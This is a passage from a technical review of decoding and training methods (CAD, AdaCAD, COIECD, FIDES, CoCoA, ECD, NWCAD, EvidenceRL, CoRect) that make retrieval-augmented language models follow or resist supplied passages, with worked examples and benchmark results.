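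The check performed even worse on changed quantities than on negations. Frias measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that the check ranks a harmful change as farther from the original than a faithful rewrite, with 0.5 being chance. For changed quantities or units, AUROC was 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, so the check usually ranked the harmful change as closer to the original. For negations, AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44.

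The likely cause is word overlap, since changing a number alters one word while a faithful rewrite may alter most of them. To separate wording from meaning, Frias built 80 pairs of texts in which reversals and faithful versions shared similar proportions of words with the original. AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine encoder configurations. For reversals and paraphrases that both kept most of the original words, the two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can contain some information about reversals, but differences in wording easily obscure it. The test sets were small, and a single annotator labelled them.

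### Errors that stay on topic

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested similarity scores on hallucinated answers. The main score gave equal weight to the cosine similarity between answer and documents, an entailment score, and the similarity of individual words. For each dataset, Sinha set a threshold intended to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

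| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Cosine similarity alone flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval as a hallucination, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A swapped answer is easy to detect because it is usually about something else. But in a manual review of 30 HaluEval examples, 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that stayed close to the source.

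When GPT-4o-mini was asked to judge whether each answer was faithful, it caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimated that the combined score would still wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers if it caught the same share of hallucinated ones.

A 95% catch rate is a demanding test, however, and a score that fails it can still be somewhat informative. On HaluEval, the average combined score was 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for faithful ones, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a hallucinated answer would score higher than a faithful one about 56% of the time.

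### Could a poor detector still be a useful penalty?

A distance that fails as a detector may still be useful as a training penalty. A detector needs one threshold that works for many different texts, whereas training needs only a gradient that helps on average. Training can also change the representation so that it encodes distinctions a general-purpose encoder misses.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, show that the distance between an answer's internal state and the evidence can be informative. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the most informative answer tokens and used about 200 labelled examples to fit a linear map that made the evidence vector comparable. Instead of ordinary distance, they used Mahalanobis distance:

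D = √( (a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d) )

Here a is the answer vector, d is the evidence vector and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors usually vary in each direction. If the second number in the World Cup vectors usually varies by only 0.1, a difference of 0.2 counts as 2. With Llama-3-8B on medical questions, this method separated faithful from unfaithful answers with an AUROC of 0.942. Yu and colleagues reject ordinary Euclidean distance, which Chen and colleagues use, because they say it separates the two kinds of answer poorly.

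The signal was weaker when the evidence supported only part of the answer. With Llama-2 on HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.99 for contradictory evidence but 0.82 for partial support. Single-token answers were also a common source of errors on HotpotQA.

Experiments with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) offer more direct evidence about training. These models learn to predict the vector of one version of some content from another version of the same content. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes LLM-JEPA, which adds a loss term for this prediction to language-model training and improves on ordinary fine-tuning. It trains on pairs such as a description and the matching code, and includes a safeguard against all vectors becoming alike. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) reports that a similar term raises the score on the mathematics dataset GSM8K by 1.8 percentage points.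 In both methods, the ordinary training loss still teaches the model which token to choose.

These results suggest that the evidence penalty could help, but a description and its code contain largely the same information, whereas an answer and its passages do not. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) note in *ER-JEPA* that even for matched pairs, strong alignment does not necessarily produce accurate predictions.

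A direct test would train the same model on the same data in four ways:

- **Plain:** the next-token loss only.
- **Input:** the evidence vector also feeds into each prediction.
- **Penalty:** the input version plus the distance penalty.
- **Mismatched penalty:** the same, except that the penalty uses the evidence vector of another question.

Comparing "penalty" with "input" would isolate the effect of the penalty. If "mismatched penalty" did as well as "penalty", the gain would come from general regularisation and not from the evidence. The test set should include NQ-Swap and passages with a changed number, an added negation or contradictory claims. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several penalty weights and measure faithfulness and answer length as well as exact match.

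### Rewarding answers that the evidence implies

EvidenceRL, by Tamo and colleagues, replaces the distance with an entailment score, which runs from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported). In their medical task, a model ranks heart diagnoses and explains its reasoning. An entailment model compares that reasoning with one section of the patient's record or one retrieved document at a time, alongside the patient's main complaint and history. The method keeps the score with the largest absolute value to avoid averaging contradictory sources.

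The total reward is

r = format + correctness + 2 · (entailment score + 1) / 2

Format is 1 if the output has the required structure. The following example treats correctness as either 0 or 1:

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Entailment score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct and supported | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| wrong but supported | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| correct but contradicted | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

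Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average here is 3.0, so only the correct and supported answer becomes more likely. The weights also give a wrong answer that the evidence supports a higher reward than a correct answer that the evidence contradicts. This encourages faithfulness to the evidence but can do harm when the evidence is wrong.

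Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score for the top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of its predictions that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose almost as much, from 38.2 to 53.9, but the three Gemma models gained less than 3 points each.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Tamo and colleagues tested the system without its evidence term. With rewards for format and correctness alone, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.5 for diagnostic accuracy and 56.4 for average grounding in the evidence. Adding the entailment reward lowered accuracy to 54.5 but raised grounding to 77.0. The share of correct and supported predictions also rose when measured with a second entailment model, by 1 to 16 points across five models, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from quirks of the first entailment model.

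Entailment models make mistakes too. On HaluEval, Sinha found that a basic entailment score wrongly flagged every faithful answer, and a stronger combination of two models flagged 57% of them. An entailment model in the deployed system that Frias tested performed close to chance on new texts (AUROC 0.53). In principle, though, entailment distinguishes support from contradiction, which a distance between vectors does not.

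Embedding similarity can still work for the narrower task of comparing two short diagnoses, which is much easier than comparing an answer with a set of documents. Tamo and colleagues used it during training to decide whether a diagnosis matched the reference. A language-model judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches found at a similarity threshold of 0.80, but that threshold missed 42% of the matches the judge accepted.

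### Matching answers from the document and from key sentences

Du and Zhao (2025), in *Evidence-Enhanced Triplet Generation Framework for Hallucination Alleviation in Generative Question Answering*, compare probabilities instead of vectors. Their method, EATQA, trains a model to predict the answer, the question and the supporting sentences, each from the other two, with the document available as well for some of these tasks. The answer loss includes the term

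0.5 · KL( P(answer | question, document) ‖ Q(answer | question, evidence) )

where "evidence" means the supporting sentences. This term encourages the model to predict the same answer from the full document as from the key sentences alone. The datasets contain no annotated evidence for this purpose, so the model proposes sentences itself. The method discards any that do not appear in the document or do not lead the model to the correct answer.

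The KL term compares answer probabilities, so "two" and "three" count as different answers even if their vectors are close. But the term would also be zero if the model ignored both inputs and answered from memory, which the other training losses have to prevent.

On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, Du and Zhao's EATQA raised the exact match of Llama-2-7B from 57.2% to 61.8%. Without the KL term, it was 61.0%. This difference does not isolate the term's effect, because the version without the term first predicted the evidence and then answered from it, while the full version answered directly from the document.

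Training also made the model somewhat more likely to depart from its own knowledge. With the document, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.2% on questions it could not answer alone, but fell from 88.8% to 85.8% on questions it could.

### Correcting hidden states during generation

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) changes the model's internal vectors without any training. The researchers converted the state after each layer into token scores for 500 knowledge-conflict questions. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. The paper attributes this to feed-forward layers that overwrite information from the passage with memorized facts, although some of the changes may be normal steps in the model's computation.

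At each step, CoRect first chooses a target token. It runs the model once with the full input and once with only the instructions, then looks for tokens that the full input makes more likely in the last few layers. It gives priority to candidates that also appear in the passage and receive attention there.

The method then finds each feed-forward layer whose output u lowers the target's score, meaning that its dot product with the target's output vector w is negative. It adds the correction

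φ = −α · (u · w / ‖w‖²) · w

Suppose w is (2, 0) and u is (−0.6, 0.5). Their dot product is −1.2, so the layer lowers the target's logit by 1.2. With α = 1, the correction is (0.6, 0) and the output becomes (0, 0.5). This removes the negative effect and leaves the second component unchanged. A larger α makes the layer raise the target's logit.

A vector penalty pulls the whole answer toward an average of the passages, whereas CoRect adjusts one direction for one target token. CoRect can therefore favour "three" over "two" even if sentences containing them have similar embeddings. The target need not appear in the passage, but a word that does appear is more likely to be chosen. If CoRect picks the wrong target, it strengthens the wrong answer.

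The table compares exact-match scores on false passages (NQ-Swap) and on multi-step questions (HotpotQA). COIECD, another decoding method, uses entropy to balance the passage against the model's memory.

| Method | NQ-Swap, Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap, Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 70.5 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| CAD | 79.4 | 80.1 | 40.3 | 36.4 |
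| COIECD | 78.6 | 70.4 | 41.9 | 37.1 |
| AdaCAD | 73.1 | 67.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 |
| CoRect | 80.2 | 79.3 | 45.7 | 41.2 |

CoRect follows false passages about as often as CAD, and it improves on greedy decoding for HotpotQA, where CAD loses about three points with both models. It also did better than simply outputting the target token, which in one example produced "Ciff Richard" where correcting the hidden states produced "Cliff Richard". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the extra model run and the changes across layers slow generation, but give no timings.

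## Changing the strength of the pull from token to token

CAD uses the same strength α at every step of an answer, but some steps need a stronger pull than others. In the earlier example of a strongly memorized "two", α has to exceed 1.94 before "three" overtakes it. Function words need far less. Suppose that after "Argentina won the title", the model gives "in" a probability of 0.80 without the passage and 0.75 with it, while "during" rises from 0.02 to 0.15 because the passage uses that word. "In" is much more likely than "during" with or without the passage, yet CAD outputs "during" at any α above 0.77, so no fixed α works for both steps.

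In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much the passage's effect varies from token to token. When Llama-3-8B answered questions from NQ-Swap, the JS divergence between p_ctx and p_pri averaged 0.58 on answer tokens, close to the maximum of 0.69, and 0.02 on function words. Answer tokens made up 5% of all tokens.

A strong pull at the wrong token can send the whole answer off topic. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) give an example in which CAD was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and answered by describing two people who had climbed it. They also compared CAD's ranking of the top 20 tokens with that of ordinary decoding. The rank correlation was 0.56 when the passage contradicted the model's memory and 0.57 when it agreed, so CAD disturbed the ranking about equally in both cases.

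### Strength from divergence

AdaCAD keeps the CAD formula but recalculates the strength at every token:

α = JS(p_pri, p_ctx)

Grounded Decoding's adaptive weight also depends on a JS divergence. With base-2 logarithms, as in Context-Fidelity Boosting, α is 0.048 in the World Cup example:

| | "two" | "three" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_ctx | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| AdaCAD, α = 0.048 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
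| CAD, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Producing "three" requires an α of about 0.104. AdaCAD's α is less than half that, so the output is still "two". As in Context-Fidelity Boosting, the pull is weakest when the passage barely changes the model's predictions. When the model has strongly memorized "two", α is only 0.010, but producing "three" would require 1.94.

The divergence also doesn't distinguish steps that need different treatment. It is 0.050 for the choice between "in" and "during", slightly more than for the choice between "two" and "three".

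Wang and colleagues noticed that the divergence tends to be low in the first few tokens of a summary, and they set a minimum α of 0.3 for long outputs. That minimum would have given "three" a probability of 0.47 and "two" a probability of 0.37, but they did not apply it to short answers.

The experiments show the same trade-off. On a sample of NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the model's memory, Llama-3-70B's accuracy was 51.6% under greedy decoding, 62.8% under AdaCAD and 79.6% under CAD. On NQ-Synth, where the passage agrees with the model's memory, accuracy was 88.2% under greedy decoding, 86.4% under AdaCAD and 64.0% under CAD. AdaCAD's highest α in each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, so the signal responds to conflict.

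Varying the strength also beat tuning a fixed one. When Wang and colleagues tuned CAD's α separately for each of five datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% when it used AdaCAD without tuning. AdaCAD's advantage over greedy decoding was small for most instruction-tuned models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained one point on average, and Mistral-7B-Instruct lost one.

### Strength from a close contest

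COIECD makes a yes-or-no decision about each candidate token. According to Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, natural text keeps a fairly steady level of entropy, so a token that departs from that level may signal a conflict. They measure the departure as

shift(y) = −ln p_ctx(y) − H(p_pri)

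where H is entropy. The method applies a softmax to the shifts, then marks tokens whose result is close to the minimum or the maximum. Marked tokens receive one score and unmarked tokens another:

marked: ln p_ctx(y) + α · ln( p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y) )

unmarked: ln p_pri(y) + α · ln( p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y) )

At the recommended α of 1, a marked token gets its CAD score and an unmarked one keeps its ordinary score, ln p_ctx(y).

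The entropy term has no effect because it is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, so the test depends only on p_ctx. With the recommended bounds, the method marks every token more than a quarter as likely as the most likely token, provided at least two tokens, including the most likely one, meet that threshold. It also marks the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, which have almost no chance of being selected. In practice, COIECD applies CAD when the leading candidates are close together and leaves the prediction unchanged when one is far ahead.

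This rule works for the World Cup question, where "two" and "three" are close in probability and CAD chooses "three". It also keeps "in", since "during" is only a fifth as likely. But it repeats CAD's error in the basketball example, where the probability of "two" is 0.20, just over a quarter of the 0.70 for "111". The ablation fits this reading of the rule. Without the bound that marks likely tokens, Llama-2-13B's exact match on Natural Questions fell from 46.2% to 44.1% under one sampling method, close to the 43.8% of ordinary decoding. Removing the other bound lowered it by 0.1 points.

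Yuan and colleagues also divided Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. On questions without a conflict, Llama-2-13B scored 73.1% with ordinary decoding, 72.4% with COIECD and 67.5% with CAD. On questions with a conflict, the scores were 38.5%, 39.9% and 40.5%, in the same order. COIECD avoided most of the drop that CAD caused when there was no conflict, but neither method gained more than 2 points when there was one.

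### Signals from inside the network

FIDES also uses the CAD formula, but reads three signals from the two runs:

- **Opposition** is the JS divergence between p_ctx and p_pri, in natural logarithms.
- **Shift** compares the model's internal vectors in the two runs. The method scales each vector to length 1, averages the distance between the runs over all layers, and divides by 10.
- **Noise** uses only the run with the passage. It is the KL divergence of the prediction read from the middle layer from the final prediction, divided by 5 and capped at 1.

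The strength is then

α = max( 0.1, 1.5 · (0.5 · Opposition + 0.3 · Shift + 0.2 · Noise) )

Yu and colleagues based the weights on the typical spread of each signal, measured without using the correct answers, and kept them fixed for all models. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so Shift cannot exceed 0.2 and α cannot exceed about 0.91. FIDES's pull is therefore always weaker than CAD's at α = 1.

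In the World Cup example, Opposition alone would give a strength α of 0.025, so the minimum of 0.1 applies, which is just below the 0.104 required to produce "three". A Noise value of 0.5 would raise α to 0.17 and change the answer. However, Noise measures how much the prediction changes in the later layers, not whether the passage disagrees with memory, and such changes can happen for reasons unrelated to conflict.

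The tests used NQ-Swap and versions of PopQA and TriviaQA in which GPT-4 had replaced the answer in each passage with a false one. "Context fidelity" is how often the model gave the passage's answer when a question came with a passage. The table shows it for three models on NQ-Swap.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.8 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
| CAD | 75.5 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
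| AdaCAD | 77.9 | 84.2 | 86.8 |
| FIDES | 81.7 | 88.2 | 92.5 |

Across all three datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, FIDES beat AdaCAD by 3.0 to 12.8 points. With Llama-3-8B, FIDES took 64.5 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 59.6 for CAD and 31.4 for ordinary RAG.

In the ablation with Llama-3-8B, fidelity fell from 88.2% to 78.1% without Opposition, 82.2% without Shift and 84.8% without Noise. It was 74.2% with Opposition alone and 80.7% with α fixed at 1. The six-point loss from removing Shift is surprising, because Shift adds only about 0.04 to α on average on answer tokens.

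Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. It reports an average α of 0.842 on answer tokens, but given its averages for Opposition and Shift, that figure could be at most 0.774, even if Noise were always at its maximum. By the paper's definitions, context fidelity and overall exact match should be identical on a subset where every question has a passage, but it reports 87.7% for context fidelity and 42.9% for exact match.

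The claim that FIDES intervenes selectively is also doubtful. The pull was stronger on passages that agree with the model's memory, where there is less to correct. The reported average strength on those passages was 0.51, whereas the strengths for each type of token imply an overall average of 0.34 for the same model on NQ-Swap. The paper's rerun of AdaCAD had an average α of 0.88 on the agreeing passages. Wang and colleagues found that even the peak α averaged 0.28 on such data, although they used a larger model and altered passages. The rerun may not have reproduced AdaCAD accurately, which weakens the comparison with FIDES.

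### Mixing memory and evidence by confidence

CoCoA and Evidence-guided Contrastive Decoding (ECD) use the same two predictions but only interpolate between them. This lets them fall back on the model's memory when the passage is unhelpful, which AdaCAD and FIDES cannot do because their weakest setting gives p_ctx or goes slightly beyond it. But CoCoA and ECD cannot go beyond p_ctx. "Two" is the most likely token in both World Cup predictions, so neither method can output "three" under greedy decoding.

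Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, mix the two predictions with the power-family formula, using a weight λ between 0 and 1 on p_ctx. They calculate λ from three signals. The first is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. At the order they use, 0.5, it is

D = −2 ln Σ √( p_pri(i) · p_ctx(i) )

The second is the entropy gap, H(p_pri) − H(p_ctx), which is positive if the passage makes the model more certain. The third is peakedness, m, the difference between the two highest probabilities in p_ctx. The first two produce a conflict score s between 0 and 1:

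s = σ( D + entropy gap )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a negligible constant is left out. The weight is then

λ = σ( 5 · ln m + ln( (1 − s) / s ) )

For the World Cup question, D is 0.068 and the entropy gap is −0.209. The gap is negative because the passage makes the model's prediction less certain. This gives s = 0.46. The margin m is 0.05, and its fifth power is so small that λ is below 0.000001. The passage therefore has almost no effect, and CoCoA gives "two" a probability of 0.70.

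The formula for λ also appears to contain an error. The accompanying text describes a weight that rises with conflict, but (1 − s)/s falls as s rises. Inverting the fraction would match the description, though it would make no practical difference to the World Cup result.

In reported results, CoCoA averaged 77.9% with Llama-3-70B over six question-answering datasets, compared with 68.7% for AdaCAD and 66.5% for greedy decoding. It scored 80.8% on the NQ-Swap sample, slightly more than CAD, and only 1.6 points below greedy decoding on NQ-Synth. In long answers, it raised the average faithfulness of three instruction-tuned models by 1.2 to 2.5 points over AdaCAD.

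The ablation used Llama-3-8B on the full NQ-Swap set:

| Variant | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full CoCoA | 79.2 |
| KL instead of Rényi divergence | 76.7 |
| No entropy gap | 68.9 |
| No peakedness | 65.2 |
| Fixed λ = 0.5 | 62.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 47.8 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the formula. Interpolation cannot favour the passage's answer when both predictions favour the remembered one, so mixing in memory should not make a model follow more false passages. Yet even a fixed λ of 0.5 beat greedy decoding by almost 15 points. Mixing might have reduced formatting errors, such as answers that run on, or the code that produced the results may differ from the published formula.

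ECD uses a different kind of confidence, based on the model's logits. The "evidence" in its name refers to these logits, not to retrieved passages. Sui, Xu and colleagues argue in *ECD* that probabilities show only how strongly the model prefers one token to the others. If several answers are correct, as with a request to name a programming language, the probabilities are spread out even when the model knows the subject well. The paper treats large logits as a sign that similar text was common in the model's training data.

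The method keeps the 25 largest logits, a₁ to a₂₅, and sets any negative ones to zero. It uses them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities, with larger parameters meaning more support. With A as the sum of the logits and ψ as the digamma function, it computes

relative uncertainty = −Σ (a_k / A) · ( ψ(a_k + 1) − ψ(A + 1) )

absolute uncertainty = K / Σ (a_k + 1), with K = 25

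The overall uncertainty U is their product. ECD computes it for both runs and mixes their logits:

w = U_pri / ( U_pri + U_ctx )

final logits = logit_pri + w · ( logit_ctx − logit_pri )

The paper compares the logits (10, 8, 5) with (82, 80, 77). Both give the same probabilities, about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, but with K = 3 their overall uncertainties are 0.118 and 0.014. If the smaller logits came from the question alone and the larger ones from the run with the passage, w would be 0.90, while a rule based on the entropy of the probabilities would treat the two runs the same.

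But the second set is the first with 72 added to every logit. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine this constant. The constant's size may still reflect how familiar the text is, but this needs experimental evidence for each model.

Sui and colleagues tested three Llama chat models on four question-answering datasets, giving them the top Wikipedia passage from a search system. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 51.9% with ECD, 49.6% with the best earlier method, 47.3% with ordinary RAG and 44.7% with CAD. ECD's adaptive weight beat the best fixed w by 0.9 to 5.3 points, depending on the dataset. The ablations did not separate relative from absolute uncertainty, so they do not show how much the new signal contributes.

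ECD improved on ordinary RAG mainly when retrieval was poor. On Natural Questions, ECD scored 62.2% and ordinary RAG 62.5% when given passages known to contain the answer. With the tenth-ranked search result instead, ECD scored 45.2% and ordinary RAG 22.4%. On NQ-Swap, ECD scored about the same as ordinary RAG and lower than CAD, which is consistent with the limits of interpolation.

### The same steps under each rule

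The table shows whether each method selects the intended token under the published rules, given the invented probabilities above and assuming greedy decoding and a full-sized vocabulary.

| Step and intended token | α needed | AdaCAD | COIECD | FIDES | CoCoA and ECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup, "three" | above 0.10 | no | yes | usually | no |
| Function word, "in" | below 0.77 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
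| Basketball, "111" | below 0.58 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Strongly memorized "two", "three" | above 1.94 | no | no | no | no |

All five methods fail in the last row, where the model is least responsive to the passage. They infer the need for a pull from the model's own predictions, which the passage barely changes in this case. FIDES does best overall, but its success on the World Cup question depends mostly on Noise.

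### Disagreement and confidence are not truth

Divergence reflects a change in the prediction caused by the passage, and confidence measures how strongly the model favors a prediction. Neither measures whether the passage is correct, so the adaptive rules, like CAD, could treat the World Cup passage the same way if it were wrong about the third title.

Absolute confidence has the same limit. Argentina had two World Cup titles from 1986 until 2022, so "two" would appear often in training text from those years. Large logits for "two" would reflect reporting that was accurate for decades but is now out of date.

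Yu and colleagues describe FIDES as a way to follow documents and warn that it "can faithfully follow wrong evidence". In their main tests, a higher fidelity score means that the model repeated more false statements. For example, one altered passage gives helium the atomic number 1, and when asked which element has that number, the model is expected to answer "Helium". A gate that can turn away from the evidence, as in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, addresses a different problem.

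Agreement between the passage and the model's memory doesn't prove that an answer is true either. To build NQ-Synth, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer in each passage with the one Llama-3-70B gave from memory, right or wrong. The fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, but the model answered 22, so the passage was changed to 22 and the benchmark counts that as correct. An adaptive method that detects little conflict here and leaves the prediction alone is working as designed but still gives a false answer.

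## Irrelevant, wrong and contradictory evidence

Search systems return bad passages along with good ones. Some only repeat information the model already has or don't help answer the question, some are false, and some contradict other passages in the same input. A good answer is unaffected by irrelevant or false passages and is based on the better of two that disagree. CAD and most of its adaptive variants treat all these cases the same way, by strengthening whatever change the passages made to the model's prediction.

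### Passages with nothing to add

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal use the term "neutral regression" for cases where a model answers a question correctly on its own but changes its answer when given a passage that provides no reason to do so. In one example, the model correctly answered on its own that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978" under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA.

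Tao and Agrawal wrote three types of passages for questions from NQ-open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions. Restated passages repeat the correct answer. Distractor passages contain a plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as a nearby year. Helpful passages supply the answer to questions the model gets wrong on its own. There are 651 restated, 763 distractor and 637 helpful examples.

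From this pool the researchers drew three filtered sets of 300. In the restated and distractor sets, the model already answers correctly and confidently without a passage, so any score below 100% is a regression. In the helpful set, the model is wrong without the passage and right with it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Ministral-3-8B. They also tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 with and without passages, but not with contrastive decoding, which needs logits that the commercial interface does not provide. Adding passages, especially distractors, made the models miss some questions they had answered correctly without them, so contrastive decoding is not the only cause of neutral regression.

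The next table shows exact match on unfiltered questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, in that order. NWCAD is the method Tao and Agrawal propose.

| Method | Restated | Distractor | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 58.4 / 41.7 | 60.4 / 44.0 | 3.0 / 7.1 |
| Ordinary decoding with passage | 77.6 / 69.7 | 36.2 / 36.4 | 51.9 / 43.9 |
| CAD | 60.4 / 42.8 | 11.4 / 26.6 | 53.1 / 43.0 |
| AdaCAD | 80.0 / 80.6 | 31.4 / 30.4 | 55.4 / 61.4 |
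| CoCoA | 72.8 / 68.8 | 64.6 / 16.8 | 59.9 / 57.6 |
| NWCAD | 84.4 / 85.4 | 66.0 / 46.0 | 64.1 / 63.2 |

CAD loses almost all the benefit of a passage that states the correct answer, probably for the same reason that it makes an error in the basketball example.

It is less certain that distractors do harm under ordinary decoding. When GPT-4o-mini judged the meaning of the answers instead of their exact wording, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% without distractors and 51.3% with them, and the 70B model scored about the same either way. CAD still did badly, at 32.5% and 29.8%. Some of the drop under exact match may therefore come from changes in wording.

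Not all the distractors are neutral. One question asks when the Articles of Confederation took effect, which was March 1, 1781. According to its distractor passage, it took until 1780 for all the states to ratify the articles and put the new government into operation, which gives a false answer to the question. Because the prompt told the models to use only the supplied references, a model that answers "1780" has followed its instructions. The distractor set therefore also tests whether models resist false evidence.

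### Choosing a prediction instead of blending two

NWCAD usually selects one of the two predictions and leaves it unaltered. At each token it works as follows:

1. It runs the model with and without the passage and computes the JS divergence between p_ctx and p_pri, using the 50 most likely tokens from each.
2. If the divergence is at most 0.3, and the top token in p_pri leads the second by at least 0.30, it takes the next token from p_pri.
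3. Otherwise, if the top token in p_ctx leads the second by at least 0.05, it takes the next token from p_ctx.
4. If neither condition holds, it uses a contrastive method, which is CoCoA by default.

In the basketball example, the method correctly outputs "111". In the World Cup example, the divergence is 0.033 and "two" leads "three" by 0.50 in p_pri, so NWCAD keeps the wrong answer, "two". As with AdaCAD, a small divergence can also mean that a useful passage had little effect on the model's output.

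Under greedy decoding, the method guarantees that whenever step 2 selects p_pri, the next token is the one the model would have produced after the same partial answer without the passage. If step 2 selects p_pri at every token, the whole answer is the same as without the passage. Once one token comes from p_ctx, the rest of the answer may also change. The method does not guarantee that step 2 will apply whenever a passage is uninformative, or that the model's own answer is correct.

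Raising the divergence limit protects more correct answers but blocks more useful corrections. The first three rows below show Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the filtered sets with only the test in step 2, and the last row shows the full method.

| Divergence limit | Restated | Distractor | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 90.2 |
| 0.3 | 96.8 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 45.5 |
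| 0.3, full method | 97.4 | 89.4 | 97.1 |

Even the full method lost about one in ten correct answers when given distractors. Another table in the paper gives 79.4% for the same setting, which would mean losing about one in five. The unfiltered distractor results for this model vary even more, with scores of 66.0%, 46.9% and 31% on samples of different sizes. On the smallest sample (100 questions), the model scored 50% without passages, 29% with them and 31% with NWCAD, so NWCAD recovered little of the loss. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the filtered Llama-3.1-8B sets themselves, but reused them unchanged for the other two models.

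Contrastive mixing was rarely necessary, and NWCAD used it for only 1% to 2% of tokens. On distractor questions, 74% of tokens came from p_pri, while on NQ-Swap 60% came from p_ctx. Removing step 4 left accuracy unchanged on 100 questions of each type and raised it by one point on NQ-Swap. Tao and Agrawal conclude that the main task is deciding when to use the passage, and that the strength of the contrast matters much less.

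One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. On the filtered sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.5% when step 4 used CoCoA and 74.2% when it used CAD. Only 6% to 11% of answers used step 4, and changing the contrastive method cannot affect the others, so it could explain at most 11 points of that 16-point gap.

### False passages

A false passage can change the prediction greatly, and a rule that looks for small changes will then miss it. Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to test this case. The benchmark adapts its questions to what each model knows and contains 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three phrasings of a question, a passage that gives the correct answer, and a copy of that passage with the answer replaced by another name of the same type.

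Each model first answers all three phrasings without a passage, once with greedy decoding and several times with sampling. A fact counts as known if the greedy answer and enough of the samples are correct for every phrasing, and as unknown if all three phrasings fail. The researchers discard facts with mixed results. Between 11% and 20% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model.

The correction set pairs unknown facts with correct passages, the resistance set pairs known facts with false passages, and the agreement set pairs known facts with correct passages. Each set has 400 examples. The benchmark leaves out cases where memory and passage are both wrong, because mixing two wrong predictions is unlikely to produce the right answer.

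The table shows exact match on the resistance set, where the correct response is to keep the remembered answer. ARR stands for Adaptive Regime Routing.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 91.50 | 71.75 | 74.25 | 94.25 |
| Ordinary decoding | 4.50 | 5.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| CAD | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| COIECD | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
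| AdaCAD | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| CoCoA | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| ARR | 33.25 | 22.50 | 15.75 | 17.00 |

Every contrastive baseline scored below 3.5, mainly because of the false passage rather than contrast. Even under ordinary decoding, a single false passage displaced nearly all the correct answers, leaving scores of only 1.00 to 5.25. For example, all four models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without a passage, but answered "Lyon" under ordinary decoding when given a passage that names Lyon.

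CAD did more damage on the correction set, where it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 59.5 to 21.75.

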